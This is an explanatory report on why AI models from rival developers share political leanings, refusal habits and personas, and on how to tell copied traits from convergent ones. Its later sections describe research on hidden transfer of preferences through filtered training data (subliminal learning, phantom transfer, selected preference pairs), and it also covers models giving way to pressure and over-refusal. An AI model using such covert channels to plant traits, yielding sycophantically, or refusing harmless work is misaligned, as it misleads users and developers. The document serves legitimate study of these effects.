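# Why Different AI Models Share Values, and How to Tell Copying from Convergence

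## Two questions about a shared value: where it came from and why it spread

Competing companies in several countries build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Yet the models often give similar answers to political questions, refuse similar requests and present themselves as similar characters. One common explanation is that these traits passed from model to model, because developers train new systems partly on text that older systems wrote. Another is that developers worked separately under the same pressures from customers, human raters and regulators, and reached the same result without copying.

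In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 contested questions to nine models from six developers: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. They worded each question in three ways and took each model's majority answer. All nine models answered that American foreign policy is imperialist, and only Mistral's model changed sides in any of the wordings. But on human rights in Xinjiang, DeepSeek's model sided with the Chinese government against the other eight.

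American domestic politics shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test in which the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so almost as often. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social media site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Google's Gemini mostly presented both sides. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, seven of eight models leaned left, while the average for xAI's Grok was statistically indistinguishable from the centre. These figures mean little without a matched baseline, which is the similarity we would expect between unrelated respondents answering the same question.

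Here, a model's "value" means a stable tendency in what it favours, refuses or presents itself as, measured from its behaviour. The term does not imply inner conviction, and the choice of measurement matters. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found that they all clustered to the left of the average member of parliament. When he put 48 real Swiss referenda to leading models, most sided more often with centre and centre-right parties. Models can therefore share a value on abstract questions without showing it on concrete ones.

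### How a value gets into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a model in stages. They first collect text, mostly from the internet, and filter it. In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict this text from billions or trillions of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but has not yet learnt to act as an assistant.

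Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people rate its answers and adjust it towards the ones that rate well. For tasks such as mathematics, they use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. All this takes much human labour, which developers increasingly reduce by using synthetic data, or text generated by software. In distillation, for example, they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to give a small model some of the skill of a large one.

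A value can enter at each of these points. Companies choose which text to include, and Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher whom Schaul interviewed, said that the data tends to reflect the values of people in Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. Raters apply their own judgement of what a good answer is. After training, companies add standing instructions that steer the finished product. A model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up the teacher's habits. This can happen without anyone planning it, because web pages now contain a good deal of chatbot-written text, which a later model may learn from in pretraining. A lineage is a set of models linked by inherited weights or by training on one another's outputs, so two models from rival companies can belong to the same lineage.

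### Hitchhiking and convergent selection

Both terms come from evolutionary biology, and one human gene illustrates them. Most people lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, as the gene for the enzyme lactase becomes less active. Many Europeans carry a one-letter change in their DNA that keeps the gene active. *The impact of natural selection on health and disease*, a review of human genetics, notes that carriers of this change also share an unusually long stretch of DNA around it. Natural selection favoured the change, and neutral variants close to it became common too because parents passed on the whole stretch together. Biologists say a trait is hitchhiking when it spreads because it is inherited together with something that is selected, rather than because it is selected itself.

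Herding peoples in Africa also digest milk as adults, often without the European variant. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* lists four other variants associated with the ability in sub-Saharan Africa. Different mutations arose in different places, and the same advantage made them common. This is convergent selection, in which similar pressures favour the same trait in lineages that acquired it independently.

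Evolutionary ideas apply fairly directly to AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches a biological variant with a modified model, a generation with a cycle of improvement, and natural selection with the evaluations developers use to decide what to keep. A value can spread faster among models because a model can pass on what it learnt in training, whereas an animal's young do not inherit what it learnt.

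In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated how selection affects a trait that nobody tests. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers: its effect on the model's test score and its real value to the world. A model with score $F$ leaves descendants in proportion to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is. Real value plays no part in reproduction. When the two numbers were uncorrelated, the average real value in the final population stayed near zero (−0.03). When they were perfectly correlated, it reached 0.40. Final test scores were about the same in both cases. Like real value in the simulation, a political lean that no developer tests for will spread only as far as it correlates with something developers do select for.

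Laboratory experiments have produced such a case with real models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer opinion polls like a particular social group, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then trained smaller student models only on the teachers' answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The students shifted towards their own teacher's politics, even when they came from a different company's model family, so a developer who wanted only to teach a student mathematics would also have shifted its politics.

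### Why the usual choice hides two questions

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* says Grok probably gave left-leaning answers in the Post's test because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. Barmettler considers training on human ratings the leading candidate for why models converge. These explanations can all be true of one model. For example, Grok could have picked up a lean from another chatbot's text, and raters could then have rewarded that lean.

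The choice between copying and convergence combines two questions whose answers can vary separately, namely where a value came from and why it spread. A model may have copied the value from another model, drawn it from a common source (older material, mainly human writing, that several lineages used without copying one another), or arrived at it independently. The value spread either because raters, customers, tests or rules favoured it, or because it came along with something else they favoured.

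Biologists already treat where a trait came from and why it spread as separate questions. Fraser and Whiting (2019), in *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*, give three ways in which separate populations can come to carry the same favoured variant: it can arise by new mutation in each, descend to all of them from a common ancestor, or pass from one to another by interbreeding. They call all three convergent evolution, since selection acts separately in each population, but this report uses "convergent selection" only for independent origin. Geneticists can test which of the three is most common. *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte* found that many variants in maize and its wild relative teosinte were beneficial in several populations, and that independent mutation was by far the least common way those populations had acquired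 them. Evidence that a trait is useful in many places therefore doesn't show that it arose many times, and proof that it was copied doesn't rule out that it was useful.

Two findings in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) suggest how a developer could copy a value from another model and then keep it because it is useful. Tang and Yen trained one version of a teacher model to avoid actions that risk harm to people, and another to accept the risk. Student models then learnt from the teachers' correct answers to ordinary science questions. The cautious teacher's students generally became more cautious, although the effect was weak for one of the two teacher families. Separately, further training on preferred and rejected answers made the students more cautious. If a company distils a model from a cautious teacher and then rewards caution, the model's caution is both inherited and selected, and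 it is hard to tell from the finished model which contributed more.

Shared refusals are the most likely case of convergent selection. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals common to all major models, such as refusals to give instructions for making weapons, from refusals specific to one developer, such as those of DeepSeek's R1 model on Chinese politics. Every company has its own legal and commercial reasons to want the common refusals, which makes selection plausible. These reasons don't show whether each model learnt the refusals separately, because a company can copy a refusal it would have wanted anyway.

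A habit can also arise independently as a by-product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had rewarded a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward scored answers with creature words higher. The habit was unintended and arbitrary, since it brings no advantage and could as easily have been a different one. It later appeared outside the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. By OpenAI's account, reusing model outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit, so a by-product of one reward could persist as a hitchhiker.

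The evidence for common sources is more indirect. Alali and colleagues found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the country whose language the question was asked in. They took this as a sign that some political stances come from pretraining text. If so, models from separate developers that are pretrained on the same newspapers and websites will start with some of the same stances, whatever behavior the developers later reward.

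The table compares these cases. Its categories are this report's own, not an established classification, and the examples are illustrations whose explanations are not settled.

| Combination | Origin | Cause of spread | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | Copied from another model | Came along with something favoured | Students of Liu and colleagues take on a teacher's politics with its mathematics |
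| Copied, then kept because it pays | Copied from another model | Favoured itself | A student inherits caution about harm, and later training rewards caution (Tang and Yen show each step) |
| Convergent selection | Independent | Favoured itself | Companies separately train models to refuse weapons instructions |
| Independent by-product | Independent | Came along with something favoured | A reward for playfulness at OpenAI produces goblins |
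| Common source | Older human writing | Either | Models trained on the same web text lean towards the side whose language the user writes in |

### What depends on the answer

Nine models agreed in the study by Alali and colleagues, but four of them were from OpenAI, so the nine came from at most six developers, and from fewer lineages if some of the six trained on others' outputs. Barmettler partly addressed this problem by repeating his questionnaire analysis with 27 model families instead of 66 models, and reached the same conclusions. But families with different owners are not independent either if one learnt from another. A user who gets the same opinion from five chatbots may have consulted only one source. Even if the five reached it independently, their agreement would mainly be evidence of a common pressure rather than evidence that the opinion is right.

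Where a shared value came from and why it spread also affect how long it would last. A value that spreads only by hitchhiking depends on which model the others learn from. In Tang and Yen's experiments, students became more or less cautious depending on the teacher, so a new market leader with a different disposition could change its imitators too. A value that customers and raters favour should outlast the leader, but it is not obvious that they favour the left-leaning answers. Schaul cites a survey of 10,000 Americans in which people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party, and most of the models he tested did not give neutral answers.

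Changing a shared value requires knowing where it came from. If a model copied the value from another model's data, developers need to check that teacher model, and Liu and colleagues warn them not to assume that task data labelled by a model is free of values. If a reward produced the value, cleaning the data will not be enough. OpenAI both removed the reward behind the goblin habit and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so the coding product built on it needed a written instruction to suppress the habit.

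Later training does not reliably remove inherited values. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of a model, with political leanings ranging from one extreme to the other. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly balanced opinions brought them all close to the middle. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left them near where they had started when applied to the same balanced material. Tang and Yen found a similar limit with caution about harm. Their preference training made the students more cautious, but those that had learnt from the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those that had learnt from the unmodified teacher.

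## How similar the models' values are against a fair baseline

Two people who have never met will often give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If a share $p$ of the population would say yes, two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That is 50 per cent when opinion splits evenly and 68 per cent when four people in five would say yes. In the second case, nine strangers would all say yes about 13 per cent of the time, so about three of 24 such questions should get a unanimous yes by chance. Only agreement above this chance baseline needs a special explanation, such as copying between models.

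A model's agreement with itself gives a rough upper limit on how much we can expect it to agree with another model. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, collected about 300 lists of dates in world history from models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two lists from ChatGPT had on average 18 events in common out of 100, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini had 14, so changing the company made little difference. But we can't tell whether 14 is a lot, because the experiment did not include lists written by people, such as history teachers, for comparison.

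### Political leanings

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 assistant models in the winter of 2023–24, running each test ten times per model. He asked every question separately, in neutral wording that varied at random, and told the model to choose one of the permitted answers. On the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to +10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left of centre) and −4.19 on the social axis (libertarian). The standard deviation was about 1.7 on each axis, so the models were fairly close together. Nearly all the other tests also put them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist.

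Rozado measured how far the models scored from zero, a point set by each test's designers. The models leaned relative to that point, but a group of people with similar education might have scored much the same. He also tested five base models, which scored near the centre, but on average 42 per cent of their answers were unusable, and he called the result inconclusive. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), base models again scored near the centre on orientation tests, while three other methods found a very mild left lean.

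Later models show the same lean. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the Political Compass propositions in English. Scores run from −1, for a model that always takes the left-wing or libertarian side, to +1 for the opposite. All eight models scored below zero on both axes. DeepSeek's two models had the highest and lowest economic scores, −0.567 and −0.917, and both of Meta's models tied for the lowest. On this measure, we can infer little about a model's political position from which company made it.

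Barmettler had a human comparison, because members of the Swiss National Council had filled in the same voter questionnaire as his models. Respondents could answer no (scored 0), rather no (25), rather yes (75) or yes (100). He scored the agreement between two sets of answers $a$ and $b$ as

$$100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a-b)^2}}{100^2}\right),$$

where the bar means the average over all questions. He took one leading model from each of 19 families. Pairs of these models scored 92.3 on average, and pairs of politicians from the same party scored 88.6. The models thus closed about a third of the gap between party colleagues and perfect agreement. This is a demanding baseline, since people join a party partly because they share its views.

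Some of the excess may come from how strongly the models answer rather than which side they take. Under this formula, two respondents who disagree score 75 if they answer "rather yes" and "rather no", but zero if they answer "yes" and "no". If models choose the milder options more often than politicians do, they will look more alike without sharing more opinions. Politicians also have a reason to stand out when they fill in a public questionnaire before an election, and models do not.

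The models moved towards the centre on the referenda, for which Barmettler gave them the short summary from the official voting booklet and asked for a yes or a no. The eight models with usable answers had favoured the Social Democrats over the Centre party by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but favoured the Centre by 22 points on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referenda.

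The models also differed more from one another. In German, xAI's Grok approved 3 of the 48 proposals and Meta's Llama about 31, so those two must have disagreed on at least 28. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes and the next most accurate model did so in 46, so they agreed on at least 45. That agreement may be weak evidence of shared values, because both models could have been trained on the results. Barmettler considers this possibility the most serious problem for the comparison with voters, although the models he could check did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release.

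Surveys of broader cultural values also give mixed results. The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries by their citizens' answers to ten questions on topics such as trust, religion and abortion. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same questions to twelve models and compared their answers with those from 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half.

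Within that half, some models from rival companies were close together, and some from the same company were far apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o was about half a unit from Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, but about three units from GPT-4o-mini, also made by OpenAI. Two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 were nearly five units apart. These positions are imprecise, though. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. The half-unit gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o and Yi-6B are nearly alike, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is larger than any shift that tone produced.

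Nguyen and Ahmad expressed the problem as a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the variation when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation across rewordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the average answers of different models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so the noise was often larger than the differences between models. The ratio can be high because models answer erratically or because they agree with each other, which shrinks the denominator. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank models by culture, but it isn't evidence that they hold different values.

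### Refusals

Models from different companies tend to refuse more often on the same subjects, but they refuse in different ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined scenarios in which being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. Every model refused more often on some sensitive topics than it did elsewhere. But OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals to risky requests much more often than the others, while Anthropic's Claude models usually added some explanation.

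Older models often refused with a stock phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, built on the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Meta's Llama-3.1-8B used "I can't fulfill that request" instead. The two phrases do the same job, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and the companies had settled on different ones. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

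Needless refusals also depend heavily on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) instructed 16 open models to answer as a person from a particular social group, which sometimes made them refuse a harmless task. These refusals fell sharply in later versions of Llama and Qwen but rose in the second generation of Google's Gemma.

The largest comparison looks at what models do when a user keeps pushing. For *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) wrote nine four-turn scenes and sent the same wording to 60 models from 13 companies. In one scene, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, then says their job is at risk. Parikh decided in advance which position a model ought to keep in each scene. Six language models then labelled each conversation by whether the model held that position or gave way,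 and how. Parikh checked a sample of these labels against human readers' labels.

Newer, more capable models gave way less. The rank correlation between giving way and a public capability index was −0.64 on the three scenes used to develop the labels and −0.69 on six scenes written afterwards. Parikh found the same relation within companies, most clearly on the later scenes, so several developers have moved the same way over time. He could not separate the effect of capability from that of recency. Companies still differed considerably. On the later scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7 per cent of conversations, OpenAI's in 38 per cent and Meta's in 58 per cent. Most of that difference came from one turn of one scene.

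These numbers don't measure how alike refusals are overall, because both Parikh and the stress-testing study concentrated on cases that divide models. Parikh kept a later scene only if a trial group of eleven models split on it. That is a sensible way to find differences, but it leaves out requests that every model refuses. There is also no human comparison. A suitable one might be customer-service staff at unrelated companies who receive the same requests, since their employers also have reputations to protect and they would probably refuse many of the same things.

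### Personas

How a model refuses is part of the character it presents, and Parikh found that this depends on the company more consistently than whether it refuses. Six of his 17 labels for manner varied by company, and four of those varied again on the later scenes. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, give a warning and offer an alternative. OpenAI's did less of all three and hardly ever cited their own rules. Google's often referred to themselves and to being an AI when someone asked them to do something. Every model received the same short instruction, without the standing instructions that companies add to their own products, so the differences probably come from training.

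As a baseline for these differences, Parikh shuffled the company names at random among the models. The shuffled names explained about 16 per cent of the variation in a typical label, and rarely more than 28 per cent. The real names explained 57 per cent of the variation in expressions of empathy, even after he left out the labels produced by Anthropic's models. However, manner is harder to judge than giving way. Agreement among three human readers on manner was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

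Models group differently when they are asked directly about their values. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots* described a comparison of chatbots as of February 2025. Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek put more weight on following rules, while others favoured independence of thought and action. These three models are French, American and Chinese, so nationality alone does not explain the grouping. Like the refusal results, these results show more about how personas differ than about how much they have in common.

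### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

People who complain that chatbots all sound the same often mean that they produce the same ideas in the same phrases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They had each model answer every request 50 times and reported detailed results for 25 models. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts nearly match and close to 0 when they have little in common.

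The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and when asked to advertise phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, but both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The researchers suggested shared data or contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but said the cause remained unclear.

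For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though they note that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows why a matched baseline matters. One request in the collection asked for a blurb about an invented religion, and another asked what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to these share no topic or vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same request would look similar by comparison.

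Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original study's answers from 43 of its models. To separate the ideas, they grouped the answers by their embeddings for 50 requests, and had a language model label the main idea in each answer for 15. The table compares their results with the original ones.

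| Pairs of answers compared | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |
| Same request, different models (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.71–0.82 | – |

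Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of strong convergence, but between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass that threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that an effect remains, since the original study's pairs pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often. But those pairs came from single models answering repeatedly, so the ratio partly measures how much a model repeats itself. For different models, the closest comparison in the table is between averages of 0.71 to 0.82 and a floor of 0.70 to 0.72, which is a much smaller margin and almost zero for some pairs of models.

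We would expect unrelated people's answers to be more similar than this floor, because Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately excluded pairs that shared an idea, and people often share ideas. When they labelled the original time metaphors, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent weaving. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small pilot, but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

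Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after Wenger and Kenett accounted for the structure of the responses. Models are therefore probably more alike than people in creative work, but these tests don't measure how much more alike they are on the everyday requests that Jiang and colleagues used.

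The dispute supports a general rule of measuring similarity against a matched baseline before looking for its cause. If people chose the river as often as models do, human writing would be enough to explain the models' choices, and there would be no excess similarity to attribute to copying between models. Similarly, models score 92 on Barmettler's political questionnaire, 4 points higher than party colleagues, and the amount that needs a special explanation is closer to those 4 points than to the full 92.

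### Wording, language and context

Models that give similar answers under one set of conditions may not do so under another. Among the answers they could classify, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 48 per cent of metaphors used the most common idea. Different instructions, such as telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced that share to about 35 per cent. Political positions may be less sensitive to phrasing. Barmettler cites research in which the choice of model accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in political test scores and phrasing for under 2 per cent.

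The language of a question can matter more than its phrasing. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the instructions in each. For some models, notably Cohere's Aya, scores varied little between instructions but considerably between languages. The smaller Aya model's scores were on the authoritarian right in Turkish and spread around the centre in other languages. The larger model's scores were on the libertarian left in nearly all languages. English answers were often among the most left-libertarian, so English-only studies probably overstate the models' shared lean.

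Löhr and colleagues found a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Its economic score was 0.49 further right in Czech than in English, which more than halved its left lean but did not eliminate it. In Barmettler's referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages 98 per cent of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50 per cent of the time. Two models that agree in German could therefore disagree in Romansh.

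Refusals depended just as much on circumstances. Google's Gemini refused to vote on 98 per cent of the referenda when given only a short summary in German, but on 13 per cent when given the full booklet. Grok refused more often when given more to read. The two models would have looked very different or fairly similar depending on how much text the researcher supplied.

The task in which a question appears also changes the answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options, both with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy. For 77 per cent of the country-quality pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of the settings. In another experiment,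 the models weighed outcomes against each other, such as lives in one region against lives in another. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one for another changed by a median factor of about 2.5.

Even here, all five models shifted in the same direction. Compared with their own averages, they favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer ones more when given no task. Testing the models only with bare questions would miss this pattern and make them seem more favourable to rich countries than they often are in use. It is not yet clear whether the pattern is specific to AI, because Trhlik and colleagues tested only models, and people may also choose differently when they write for an audience.

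## How one model's values pass to another through its outputs

In distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers to a list of prompts. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the student practises by predicting each answer one token at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_k \log p_{\text{student}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

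where $y_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum falls whenever the student gives a higher probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Learning the teacher's algebra reduces it, but so does learning the teacher's warnings, favourite examples and turns of phrase.

### Three routes between developers

A developer can collect a teacher model's answers on purpose, or download a dataset that someone else made using a model. The Alpaca dataset, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, pairs thousands of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. A model trained on it learns from the OpenAI model, whether or not its developer thinks of this as distillation.

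A model can influence a dataset without writing any of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the pairs where giving a model a standing instruction, such as one to love owls, most increases how strongly the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. A student trained on those pairs can take on the preference in the instruction. Developers already use models to filter text and rate answers, so a model's preferences could enter a dataset this way by accident.

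A student model can end up with stronger opinions than the text it learnt from. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers and varied the share that came from one group, such as Democrats, from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data, although less so when the models reasoned before answering.

Chatbot-written web pages, which mix with human writing in pretraining data, are another route. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture as

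$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is human writing, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the output of current models and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the total that models wrote. Suppose that half of human writing on some topic leans one way, and 90 per cent of chatbot writing does. If chatbots wrote a tenth of the collected text, 54 per cent of the total would lean that way.

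One round of training on model output changes little, but the changes can add up over repeated rounds. According to Xie and Hu, common patterns become more common with each round, while rare ones disappear. They are concerned about losing quality and variety rather than about values, but the same process would make models that share a web crawl more alike. How much more alike they become depends on $\lambda_t$, which is hard to measure because web pages are seldom labeled to show whether a person or a model wrote them.

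### Subliminal learning

A student model can learn an opinion from a teacher model's answers even after researchers remove every visible opinion from them. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they trained a student on the rest and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The student had started as the same model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named the teacher's animal.

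*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

The transfer rate depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher they had told to love cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, it named cats as its favourite in 3 per cent of answers. When they used the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, it did so in 87 per cent.

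Nief and colleagues had also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, but they went too far in concluding that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues did get transfer with full training, although it needed orders of magnitude more examples than training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can be fragile. They trained one student to continue number sequences from a teacher that favoured wolves, under the standing instruction "You are ChatGPT". The student then mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of its answers when given that instruction, but in only about 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training.

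Effects were much smaller in other tests. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with several animals, always using the same model as teacher and student. The student's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after training on numbers, and by 3.3 points after training on correct solutions to mathematics problems. The mathematics training raised it by 13 points in Google's Gemma and by less than one in Meta's Llama.

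### Why hidden traces depend on a shared base model

When the teacher and student came from different base models, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer, as Xie and Hu report. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured how far an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations on average:

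$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $x$ for a number prompt, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ for the instruction with and without the animal. Training shifted the student's activations in much the same direction as this vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference for the animal.

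By this account, a model pushed in its "cat" direction talks about cats more, as any model would. It also writes slightly different numbers, in a way that depends on its own internal connections. A student model with the same connections can predict those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, which makes it talk about cats more too. In a model with different connections, the numbers aren't linked to cats in this way. When Blank and colleagues pushed the open model OLMo in its own trait directions, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same traits had written.

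The theory also predicts which traits will pass to student models. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made it name those animals as favourites, and the students did not learn to prefer them.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek each pretrain their own base models, so if Blank and colleagues are right, values should pass between their models mainly through the visible content and style of the answers. Hidden traces should matter more among the many models that different organisations build on the same open base, such as Llama or Qwen.

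### Evidence against the limit

Some later experiments did find hidden transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used numbers to pass animal preferences between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data and architectures. A student counted as a success only if its preference exceeded that of every student in a control group. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97 per cent of students succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14 per cent succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

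Tang and colleagues got more consistent results with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But in one such pair, almost none of the preference passed once they excluded animal names from the comparison. The student had mostly learnt it from the higher probability the teacher gave to animal words, rather than from a hidden trace. And a company that buys access to a rival's chatbot usually gets the text of the answers without the full probabilities.

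Another apparent exception is phantom transfer. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the preference. Student models from other families still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. However, Feng and colleagues note that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often spot by reading. The transfer may therefore depend on content that is visible but easy to miss.

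The limit may also depend on how developers train students. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the standing instruction that would best explain a set of numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the teacher's preferred animal. The method sometimes worked even on numbers from which a student had learnt nothing. Some of these students acquired the preference when they were trained differently, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that converts tokens into activations. Data can therefore contain traces of a trait even when a student trained on it does not learn that trait.

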